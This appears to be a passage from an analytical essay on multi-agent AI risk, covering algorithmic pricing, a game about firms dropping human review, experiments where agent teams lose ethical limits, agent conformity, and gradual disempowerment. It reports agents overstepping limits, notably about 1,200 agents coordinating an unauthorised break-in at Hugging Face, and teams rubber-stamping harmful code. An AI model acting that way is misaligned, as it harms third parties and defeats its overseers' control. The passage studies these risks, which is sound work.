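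In a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise in margins at roughly 15%. Stations without local competitors gained nothing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing, and were then almost 40% higher than where none had. After adopting it, these stations matched a rival's price cuts faster but were no more likely to follow a price rise. That pattern is consistent with software that makes undercutting pointless by matching cuts quickly.

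These systems were probably obedient, since their makers advertise them as maximising profit and the stations did earn more. But nobody outside the firms saw the code or the owners' instructions, and Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company involved. The study is the best evidence here that such effects occur outside a simulation. It concerns petrol prices, which German stations must disclose, and the harm was that drivers paid a few cents more.

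### Could honest advisers strike a deal?

If language models can keep prices high without communicating, one might expect much more capable advisers to negotiate ten firms out of a dilemma. Kosoy and Shulman replied to Critch along these lines, and the argument works well in the game. The advisers draft a contract that fines any firm more than 2.5 for dropping the review and takes effect only if all ten sign. Each board signs because its firm gets 0 with the contract and −2 without it.

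A contract to keep the review doesn't need all ten signatures unless the firms insist on them. If seven firms keep the review and three drop it, the seven get −1.5 each, which is still better than the −2 each would get if all ten dropped it. If only six keep it, they get −2 each and break even. But when seven sign, the three outsiders get 1.5 each, so every firm would rather stay out and let the others sign. Requiring all ten signatures removes that option, but it lets any firm demand payment for its signature, and a new competitor can still enter the market without having signed.

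Enforcement is harder. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 10 to deter anyone. A firm can also easily fake human review by keeping an employee who approves everything unread. AI might make inspection easier, but it might also make cheating easier, since an individually obedient system does not deceive its own operator but may help that operator deceive nine others. The boards therefore need some reason to trust one another's systems, which their own adviser's honesty does not give them.

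None of the experiments tests the reply directly. The energy agents could not communicate. Each pricing experiment involved two sellers, and the high prices appeared where both could see the one number that mattered. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so, but none of this evidence rules out that better systems could succeed.

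The reply seems convincing for a few known firms under one government that can inspect and fine them. It is much weaker for hundreds of firms in rival countries, because nobody can enforce the deal and better advice cannot supply an enforcer. Even a successful deal may protect only those who sign it. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfectly aligned agents with perfect capabilities reach a result that no operator could improve on without making another operator worse off, but a cartel can meet that standard while harming its customers.

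### Whether slower progress would help

The ten-firm game supports part of the common argument that slower AI progress would give people more time to notice the problem and organise. Time alone does not change the payoffs, so ten firms that cannot make a binding agreement will drop the review whether progress takes a year or a decade. But people can use the extra time to train inspectors, pass laws and learn from small failures. Slower progress also makes cheating on an agreement less attractive. Cheating is profitable if a breach takes a year to discover and most of the industry's profit will be won within two years, but a one-year head start is worth much less if the contest lasts thirty years.

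However, slow change also gives firms longer to get used to working without review, and it gives the public fewer shocks that would force a decision. If progress is slow because the technology is difficult, everyone gets the extra time without any firm having to hold back. But a single firm that holds back voluntarily is in the same position as the firm that keeps its review while nine others drop theirs, at −4.5. A deliberate slowdown across an industry therefore requires the coordination it is supposed to make possible, unless a government imposes it. The argument for slower progress still has some force, because a slow catastrophe requires people to miss repeated opportunities to stop it, although the history of climate policy shows that they sometimes do.

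### From a loss to a catastrophe

Nothing in the game so far is catastrophic. The ten firms are poorer than they need to be, but they could bring the reviewers back next year. A threshold could make the outcome much worse. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a model in which several agents each push a shared system in a direction that helps them. No single push is big enough to reach the danger point, but together they pass it, and further effort then harms the goals it was meant to serve.

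Suppose that the seventh firm to drop its review triggers a collapse in which every firm loses 100. If the firms choose one after another and know the threshold, six will drop the review and the seventh will refuse, because it would lose 100 to gain 2.5. A large, well-understood danger can therefore stop firms from dropping their reviews, but not if a firm expects the other nine to do so anyway. It then expects the collapse whatever it does, and dropping its own review still gains it 2.5. Not knowing the threshold can also lead firms to take the risk. A firm that sees a 3% chance of triggering the collapse expects to lose 3 and holds back, while one that puts the chance at 1% expects to lose only 1 and goes ahead. Honest advisers could help in both cases, unless they share the same mistaken forecast.

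The damage must also be hard to undo. In the energy experiment, an empty reserve did not regrow by itself, and no group restored it within the run. The agents could still buy power from the grid, so they kept going. People who had exhausted their farmland would have no such supplier. The loss of human review would be similarly hard to undo if nobody remained who could do the reviewing, or if stopping the machines would cut off food and electricity.

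Finally, the losses may fall on people who have no say. If each firm loses 2 in the collapse and everyone else loses their livelihood, the seventh firm has no selfish reason to stop, however accurate its forecast is. Only someone with power over all ten firms could then stop them, and would have to act before the damage became permanent.

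## How constraints get lost when obedient models divide up a task

The ten-firm game treated each firm as a single player that knew what its board wanted. A firm run by AI would more likely consist of many agents, some of which divide work among others. Any rule the board cares about then has to reach every agent whose work it affects. If it doesn't, the firm can do harm while each agent does its own job faithfully, even without pressure from a rival.

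### One agent against an organisation of copies

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether this happens. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an organisation of several agents running on the same model. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.1, and five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

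In ten of the tasks, the agents formed a consultancy that wrote proposals for business clients. The researchers modelled each request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between it and the group.

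A panel of seven language models scored the proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics score used criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published document describing how the company wants its models to behave. On average, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the organisations on ethics, almost half the length of the scale, but lower on business value.

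Part of the ethics gap came from refusals, which received top marks and were more common when the agent worked alone. Without them, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to rate what would happen if a company carried out the plan, so cautious wording alone didn't raise a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, and only one rated each proposal, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap is just a quirk of the automated graders. The business advantage is less certain, because the business criteria explicitly penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one.

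In the other two tasks, a project manager split up the work for a software team, and coders approved one another's parts. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The other was to build a system to recommend 50 news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The researchers could run the finished programs and count the missed patients and false articles. Teams of two, four and eight agents all missed more patients and recommended more false articles than single agents did.

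### How the rule disappears

When a manager divides a task, each agent sees only its own part and the manager's instructions for it. Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts that these instructions often left out ethical limits. Agents with a broad role in the consultancy raised concerns, while those assigned web searches or financial projections delivered the work without raising any. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics explicitly.

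The agents that did object often had no effect. Other agents ignored their emails, continued with their own parts of the task and then stopped writing to them. The agent that compiled the proposal therefore heard mainly from agents that had cooperated. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

In the lending task, a bank asked for a strategy to target its most profitable customers. It had found that these borrowers often came from lower-income households and certain minority communities, and that they were profitable because they extended their loans, refinanced and paid late fees. In one example, the single agent refused and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. The multi-agent organisation proposed to look for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and sell them loans with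 features that prolong the relationship. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but all that remained of these in the proposal was a plan to document business reasons for the strategy, which would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

An example from the news task is closer to a plain mistake. The client wanted as many views as possible but limited misinformation to 5%. One agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal but loosened the limit to 20%. Another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top, and 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation. Shen and colleagues say that neither agent could see the other's work, though the coders shared a codebase and could presumably have looked. The single agent in the matching run penalised false articles but still exceeded the client's limit, with 20% misinformation.

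Teams also try more approaches than single agents. In the sepsis task, single agents mostly used one simple prompt to decide whom to treat, while the teams experimented with several methods. A wider search finds cheaper policies, including some that save money by sending sick people home.

### Whose constraint it was

In the lending example, the organisation was arguably more obedient than the single agent. The bank wanted a plan to exploit its profitable borrowers, and the organisation produced one, whereas the single agent overruled its client. However, the organisation departed from the developer's specification. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it had direct alignment with the bank but lacked social alignment.

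The news example is different because the client set the 5% limit, so the team failed its own operator even if every coder completed the part it received. A coder's operator is also hard to identify, since the coder gets its instructions from another agent. Similarly, if a board issues a rule to the top system of an automated firm, the rule could get lost on the way down even though each system below obeys the one above it.

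The strict version of the production web requires each new system to obey the same people as the system that built it, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this is harder to achieve than it sounds. But they studied cooperation within one organisation at a time, on tasks chosen to set business goals against ethics. Unlike the energy and pricing studies, their experiments included no competing firms, and they included nothing resembling an irreversible catastrophe.

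### Whether newer models do better

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows how far the organisations' ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis care | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly closed on consultancy and sepsis care. The single agents' scores hardly changed there, so the new model seems to have improved specifically at working in a group. On news recommendation, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Organisations running on Opus 4.5 still occasionally produced very unethical proposals, for instance in a task about influencing election sentiment.

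OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. This counts against the idea that dividing up a task always makes the result less ethical, but it offers little reassurance about those models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had less room to fall. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, and its organisations barely functioned. Because Claude's constitution is an odd standard for another company's models, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

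Anthropic has since replaced both Opus models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer Claude models alongside Opus 4.1. All four researchers had worked on the earlier study, so this is a follow-up, not an independent check. In their sepsis task, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. The finished program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

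No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss, and the teams tended to give up the goal of catching sepsis. Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, by about 35 percentage points with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. With Sonnet 4.6 the difference was only about 1 point.

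The sepsis gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, but this was not the start of a steady improvement. More capable models don't always do worse, though, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task. The set-up also matters. Opus 4.1 had a gap of only about 5 points here, compared with 15 on the earlier version of the sepsis task. A firm therefore can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of the model on its own, or from one test of a team.

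Results are also mixed for openly harmful tasks. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that when one copy of a model could pass such tasks to another, the share carried out in full fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Giving someone the job

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, and how agents responded if they found it would harm patients. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's concern.

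A coding agent that leaves a flaw in another agent's module alone may be doing what its instructions require, so this behaviour isn't necessarily a fault in the individual agent. Developers train models to keep to their assigned task because an agent that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can also be dangerous.

Adding a group chat or peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were asked specifically about safety. The most dependable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Teams with both changes caught about as many sepsis cases as single agents did.

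This remedy is encouraging because it doesn't require a better model, but it depends on someone knowing in advance which requirement matters. The study used the single agent's choice as its standard, but a hospital that cared more about the budget might have preferred the team's program. A firm in a competitive market might also remove the safety lead if it slowed the work down, for the same reason the ten firms dropped their human reviews.

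### Following the majority

An agent can also have all the information it needs and still go along with the group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. In a typical simulation, 50 copies of a model each held one of two opinions. The software repeatedly picked one agent, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose one. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments.

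Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B. The chance that an agent chooses A was close to

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the rest. A group can remain stuck on the opinion it would not normally favour if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is below

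√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27. With h = 0.2, an agent chooses A about 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only about 6% of the time when 95% of them support B. In the second case, the group settles with roughly 94% supporting B. With h = 0.3, the model's leaning is strong enough for the group to return to A.

The simulations largely followed this pattern. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, moved towards favouring gender self-identification over biological sex classification when they started evenly split. When 90% of them started out favouring biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with that view. Gemma always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, and Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender question. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma could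 get stuck, compared with about 30% for the GPT model in the study.

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, then later removed them. In one case, 35 of these agents were enough to change the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. An organisation could lose a safety norm in a similar way. If most agents had stopped following the norm, a new agent might copy them, even after the original reason for dropping it had disappeared.

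But the experiment gives only weak support for this. The agents had no task and saw only a list of opinions. "Misaligned" here means that a group holds the view it would not have reached from an even split, and developers and operators may not object to that view. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) studies a case closer to a safety decision. It reports that models judge risk accurately when they see the evidence alone but readily give way in a debate, and it proposes settling the safety decision before the debate begins.

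### Who speaks first

The order in which agents speak can also change the result. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess invented credit applications one after another. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and the last to speak made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 orders without changing the model or the instructions.

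Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. With a small model, they ranged from 67% to over 95%. In the same passage, the paper also gives the spread as 59 percentage points for small models and as either 14 or more than 21 for large ones, so its exact size is uncertain. *Interaction topology* in the title means who sees whose answers and in what order. *When Order Matters* (2026) cites a study of debates in which views placed later had more influence, so going first isn't always an advantage.

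Large models agreed with one another over 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error. Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as later agents deferring to the first. Some of the agreement could come from identical models reading the same application, but that would not explain why the order affected approvals.

Letting the agents decide separately removes the effect of order, though someone then has to combine their answers. With a small model, the agents approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. With a large model, they approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit. The arrangement of the agents clearly matters, but the difference between the two models rather undermines the paper's claim that safety depends on the arrangement and not on the scale of the model.

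### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, a much larger group of agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Chidichimo presents the incident as a reason to study how "individually well-aligned agents" can break rules together.

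That description doesn't seem to fit, because an agent that knowingly goes against its operator's intentions is not individually obedient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and called it a misalignment incident. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), METR found that agents recognised the attack as unintended and continued anyway. One noted that breaking into outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then decided to go on because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

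The remark about peers suggests that conformity contributed, as in De Marzo's simulations. But the remedy that worked for the sepsis teams would have been less likely to help here, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already identified the limits of their instructions. In the sepsis teams, no agent was responsible for the whole system, and a coder that left another's module alone was still within its instructions.

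## How institutions stop serving people once they no longer need them

A government could force competing firms to keep their human reviewers and require every automated company to make one agent responsible for safety. Both remedies assume that the government still wants to protect its citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, a co-founder of the research group ACS, and five co-authors argued that governments and other institutions could lose this motive without a coup or a rogue machine. They later published the argument at a machine-learning conference in a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025).

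### The six claims

1. The economy, the state and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People steer these systems explicitly, through choices such as votes and purchases, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of steering weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
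4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If the drift continues in all of them, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

None of the six claims requires a machine that disobeys. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the bank earned most from borrowers who paid late fees, which is a small example of a harmful reward.

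People steer institutions explicitly when they vote out a government or avoid a bad shop. They also steer them implicitly, because institutions need people's work and cooperation. Implicit steering is easier to overlook because no society has yet been without it. A factory that makes its town uninhabitable loses its workers. A ruler depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse his orders, and he can't let the population starve if he needs it to farm, build and fight.

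Explicit steering, through votes and purchases, partly depends on implicit steering, which people have because institutions need their work and cooperation. Customers influence a firm in proportion to what they can spend, and most people get that money from work. A government that loses an election usually leaves office, partly because it expects officials and soldiers to obey the winner. Replacing people with AI therefore removes their implicit influence, which in turn weakens their votes and purchases.

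Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and treated them brutally, because the slaves could not safely withhold it. States can also look after people whose labour they don't need, as rich democracies do when they pay pensions to people who no longer work. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, so their case doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's labour mattered.

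### From lost wages to optional citizens

*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from CBS News, uses a hammer factory to illustrate how the process begins. The owner doesn't want to lay anyone off, but has to replace the workers with robots once a competitor does.

Suppose this happens in most industries. Output triples, wages fall from 53% of output to 10%, and the government taxes all income at 30%. These numbers are invented, except for the 53%, which is close to the current American wage share.

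| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 53 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 47 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 15.9 | 9 |
| Tax on income from capital | 14.1 | 81 |

Workers now have 43% less to spend. Lower prices may make up for this, so workers are not necessarily poorer, but they matter less as customers. Firms decide what to build with other buyers in mind, such as wealthy owners, the state and other firms. Sales to these buyers can keep the economy growing even though workers spend less. This resembles the production web, a closed loop in which firms mostly supply one another.

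The government is three times richer. It used to collect 53% of its revenue from wages and now collects only 10% that way, so a general strike would do far less damage to its budget. If machines also do the work of the police and the army, it no longer needs its citizens to enforce its laws or fight its wars. Kulveit told CBS News that states that don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic, and he compared them to today's oil states.

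*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), another position paper, makes the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off but have little say in how they are governed. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can provide for people without answering to them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a windfall. But the rulers of oil states still depend on human soldiers and officials, so the comparison may understate the effects of full automation.

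### How economy, state and culture affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar drift in culture, meaning the ideas, news, art and customs that people pass on. In the past, beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear with those followers. If machines produce and spread most content, harmful beliefs no longer need healthy human followers to survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that criticise much of the paper, accepts this point.

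Pressure that starts in the economy can return to it through the state and culture. For example, automated companies become the main source of tax revenue, so ministers hesitate to restrict them. The companies also pay for most of the media, which increasingly present human judgement as slow and unsafe. Voters then see less reason to insist that people make important decisions. Officials hand over more of those decisions to AI systems and relax the rules that restricted the companies.

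*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how ordinary work with AI could move the economy and culture toward values nobody chose. Relying on a model is harmless in itself, but it can distort people's picture of the facts or lead them to value judgements that are not really their own. A team of people and AI might then produce work that reflects different values than the work of people alone would. If the mixed team is also more efficient, competition will spread its work and the values it reflects.

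The connections could also protect people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people stay much richer than AI systems, they will decide which culture sells. It adds that people who choose content that helps them flourish will visibly do better than those who let content exploit them, and that others will copy the more successful group. Kulveit replies that culture largely forms the preferences consumers bring to the market, so whoever supplies most of it also influences demand. He is probably right, but people could tell obedient systems what to write. The dependence between the three domains explains how a failure would spread, but not how it would begin.

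### When correction becomes impossible

A society can correct course during most of this process, although doing so requires greater sacrifices as the process continues. A country could rehire workers and accept lower output, or break up its largest companies. Even a revolution is a form of correction, though a terrible one. Each of these requires people who can act and whose refusal to cooperate would hurt the government.

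The public can no longer correct the state once it can enforce its decisions and supply itself without relying on people who might refuse. Until then, a government that cancels elections must worry that its soldiers, police and engineers won't cooperate. Afterwards, citizens can still object, but the government doesn't need their cooperation. Mass unemployment alone doesn't remove the public's ability to correct the state. A country could automate every office and factory and still be able to change course, as long as its soldiers were human and its elections decided who commanded them.

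*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) puts more weight on knowledge. In its account, institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people lack the expertise and social standing to contest the machines' decisions. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, similarly warned CBS News that when an automated system breaks down, nobody may be left who can repair it. Lost skills would make correction very difficult. But obedient systems could teach people again, so the loss would become permanent only if whoever controlled the systems refused to allow it, or if pressure from a rival left no time for retraining.

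Obedient systems also have operators who can order them to stop. A president or the owners of a few companies may still be able to correct the state after the public has lost all power to do so. The public's loss of power does not by itself mean that these people would lose control too.

### Ownership and taxes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes this gap. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would probably push those wages down to the cost of running them, because more computing power can quickly supply more AI workers. Governments could also tax AI wages at over 50% and give the money to people.

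The notes also answer the worry that competition punishes owners who supervise their systems. An owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without any check-ins, and remain the owner. Competition therefore rewards people for handing over decisions, but not obviously for handing over property. The notes conclude that the likely result is an extreme concentration of power in the hands of a few people. They guess that the disempowerment of everyone, despite technically aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

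Kulveit has replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that investors may struggle to keep their share of an economy as its technology changes radically. He adds that ownership can become nominal, just as Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another participant in the discussion objected that English and French kings did not lose their power so quietly, since two were beheaded and others gave way under threat.

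The ownership argument is persuasive for people with large fortunes and obedient systems, but much less so for a household that owns nothing or whose only income comes from modest savings. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but if her labour has no value, the loss could leave her with nothing to live on.

Governments could solve this by redistributing, and in the example they could easily afford to. Workers' take-home pay falls from 37.1 to 21, and replacing the lost 16.1 would take about 18% of the new tax revenue. But as the state's ability to pay grows, its need to keep workers satisfied shrinks. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. An early law would help, but a later government with less to fear from its citizens could repeal it.

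Some of the profit from AI may also go to foreign owners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this for a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom. If foreigners owned 80% of the capital in the example and the country could not tax them, its total revenue would be 25.2, less than before automation, and replacing the lost pay would take almost two-thirds of it. The country could tax the use of AI instead, but the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that such a tax would mainly make foreign models more attractive. Redistribution is therefore easier for countries that own the AI companies than for those that buy from them.

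### Votes and honest advice

Another objection is that voters would notice if wages fell while output soared. This would be an obvious election issue, and they could act on it while the state still depended on them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them.

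This is a good reason to expect some correction. But people's influence is greatest at the beginning, when the harm is small and easy to dismiss, and it shrinks while they wait for clearer evidence. Voters might also ask for the wrong thing, such as a generous payment. That would deal with the visible problem of lost income, but it could make them less concerned about who controls the automated police. They would then live comfortably, as in the case of prosperous delegation, but without the ability to take decisions back.

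*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, much as Shulman did, that honest AI advisers would warn leaders early enough for them to strike a bargain. It also says that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and that nobody has given a concrete account of how such a small group could fail.

In one of several answers from the online discussion, a defender of the argument imagines two rival groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same instruction but adds that people must remain in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will be A, and its people will have lost control. The example shows why a leader might knowingly accept that risk, but it assumes that only one group can survive and that keeping people in charge makes a group less powerful. A right to stop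 the machines takes away almost no power while nobody uses it, except perhaps in war, when an enemy might seize the off switch.

A leader might also accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for life and his AI system takes over afterwards. If enough leaders accepted, the others would find it harder to compete without doing the same. Honest advice would not prevent this, because the leader would understand the terms and still want them.

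The outcome also depends on whom a government's AI systems obey. Kulveit argues that if they serve the state as an institution, the people in office may come to approve whatever the systems recommend. If they obey the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship, though he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist that. Critics reply that officials would notice they were losing power and change the systems' instructions. That seems plausible for a president who can give such orders alone, but less so for a legislature of several hundred members who disagree about what to change.

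Advice also doesn't help people who don't want to hear it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to strengthen the argument by describing customers who choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. The companies in that story sell misaligned AI, but part of it could happen with obedient systems. For example, an assistant that says nothing about politics because its owner asked it not to isn't deceiving her.

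As with the strict version of the production web, the argument that most people would lose control is therefore much stronger than the argument that everyone would. The small group at the top would also lose control of obedient systems only if rivalry among its members were so intense that they could not stop even after an honest warning.

### Would people resist?

In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička raised a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines Kulveit's account together with a 2025 account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh describes many smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations, which build up and weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička welcomes the attention both accounts pay to politics, culture and the economy, but he thinks both portray people as onlookers.

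In both accounts, each change strengthens the next, as when economic power buys political influence. Jedlička's main complaint is that they leave out feedback in the other direction, in which people notice these changes, interpret them as a threat and organise against them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

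He also doubts the process would run the same way everywhere, and expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and with different results. The European Union has strong labour protections, and the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy more tightly than the American government does. Some people may become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their living, while others come to hate the technology, and the two sides could fight politically or even violently. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society so much that the development of AI itself changes direction.

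The criticism is fair, because an account that explains in detail why people lose their influence should also explain why they don't use it while they have it. As Jedlička notes, Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume that AI-enhanced security forces will contain it.

His historical examples are less reassuring than they first appear. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and they did not stop industrialisation. Their governments also relied on human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Future protesters could lose that advantage, so it matters whether people resist before or after governments automate the police and army. Different policies in different countries don't guarantee safety either, because the more cautious countries may have to compete with less cautious ones.

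Jedlička does not rule out gradual disempowerment. He says events could follow that course for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and governments could suppress the unrest and come out stronger. He also warns against assuming that societies will escape this danger because they have escaped earlier ones. His mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely, but he does not estimate how often they would prevent disempowerment. Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh appears to have published a reply.

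### Where the premises stand in late 2026

The US labour share, the part of economic output that workers receive as compensation, gives some idea of how far the replacement of human work has gone. It was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, which Fortune (2026) reported as the lowest since records began in 1947. Quartz (2026) put it at 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and GDN Online reports a new low of 52.9% in the second.

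The direction fits the argument, but the labour share has been falling for decades. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes, and AI cannot explain a decline that began long before anyone used it at work. The share is also still high. It fell by 0.9 percentage points in three quarters, and at that pace it would take about 36 years to reach the 10% in the earlier example. The pace could change considerably, so this figure only gives a rough idea of how far the share is from 10%.

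Hours worked are a more direct sign of displacement, and they have not fallen. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports, from preliminary official figures, that output rose 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026 while hours worked rose 0.3%. It lists the early effects of AI as one possible reason businesses are producing more with roughly the same labour, alongside other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

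Evidence about what individual firms do with AI is harder to interpret. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* mentions layoffs at Amazon, Meta and UPS during a period of record spending on AI, but a company can cut jobs and buy AI without using the AI to replace the workers. The paper also says that AI is arguably starting to do whole jobs in software, where it used to assist human workers. That would be a step towards the companies in Critch's story. The automated consultancies and software teams in Shen and colleagues' experiments were simulations with no paying customers or human owners, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI-run business could support itself.

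The political premise is the furthest from being true. More than half of American output still goes to workers, which gives the government a strong financial reason to care about them, and its army and police still consist of people. Explicit steering also still has some effect, since proposals to tax AI use have entered mainstream politics.

These figures measure the premise about the transfer of decisions least well. A company can keep its whole workforce while its managers approve whatever the software recommends, and neither the labour share nor hours worked would show it. According to CBS News, indicators of how much work people are handing to AI are a first step towards slowing the process. To track the transfer of decisions, these indicators would also have to record how often people can still reject a machine's decision and how often they do.

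## Misalignment and power-seeking as risk concepts

A ministry that approves whatever its software recommends can lose control of its own policy even though nothing is wrong with the software. Misalignment and power-seeking, two of the most widely discussed concepts in AI risk, do not cover this case because they apply only when the system itself is at fault. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) combines the two concepts in an argument with six premises, so readers can see where the argument depends on a misaligned system.

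### Carlsmith's argument

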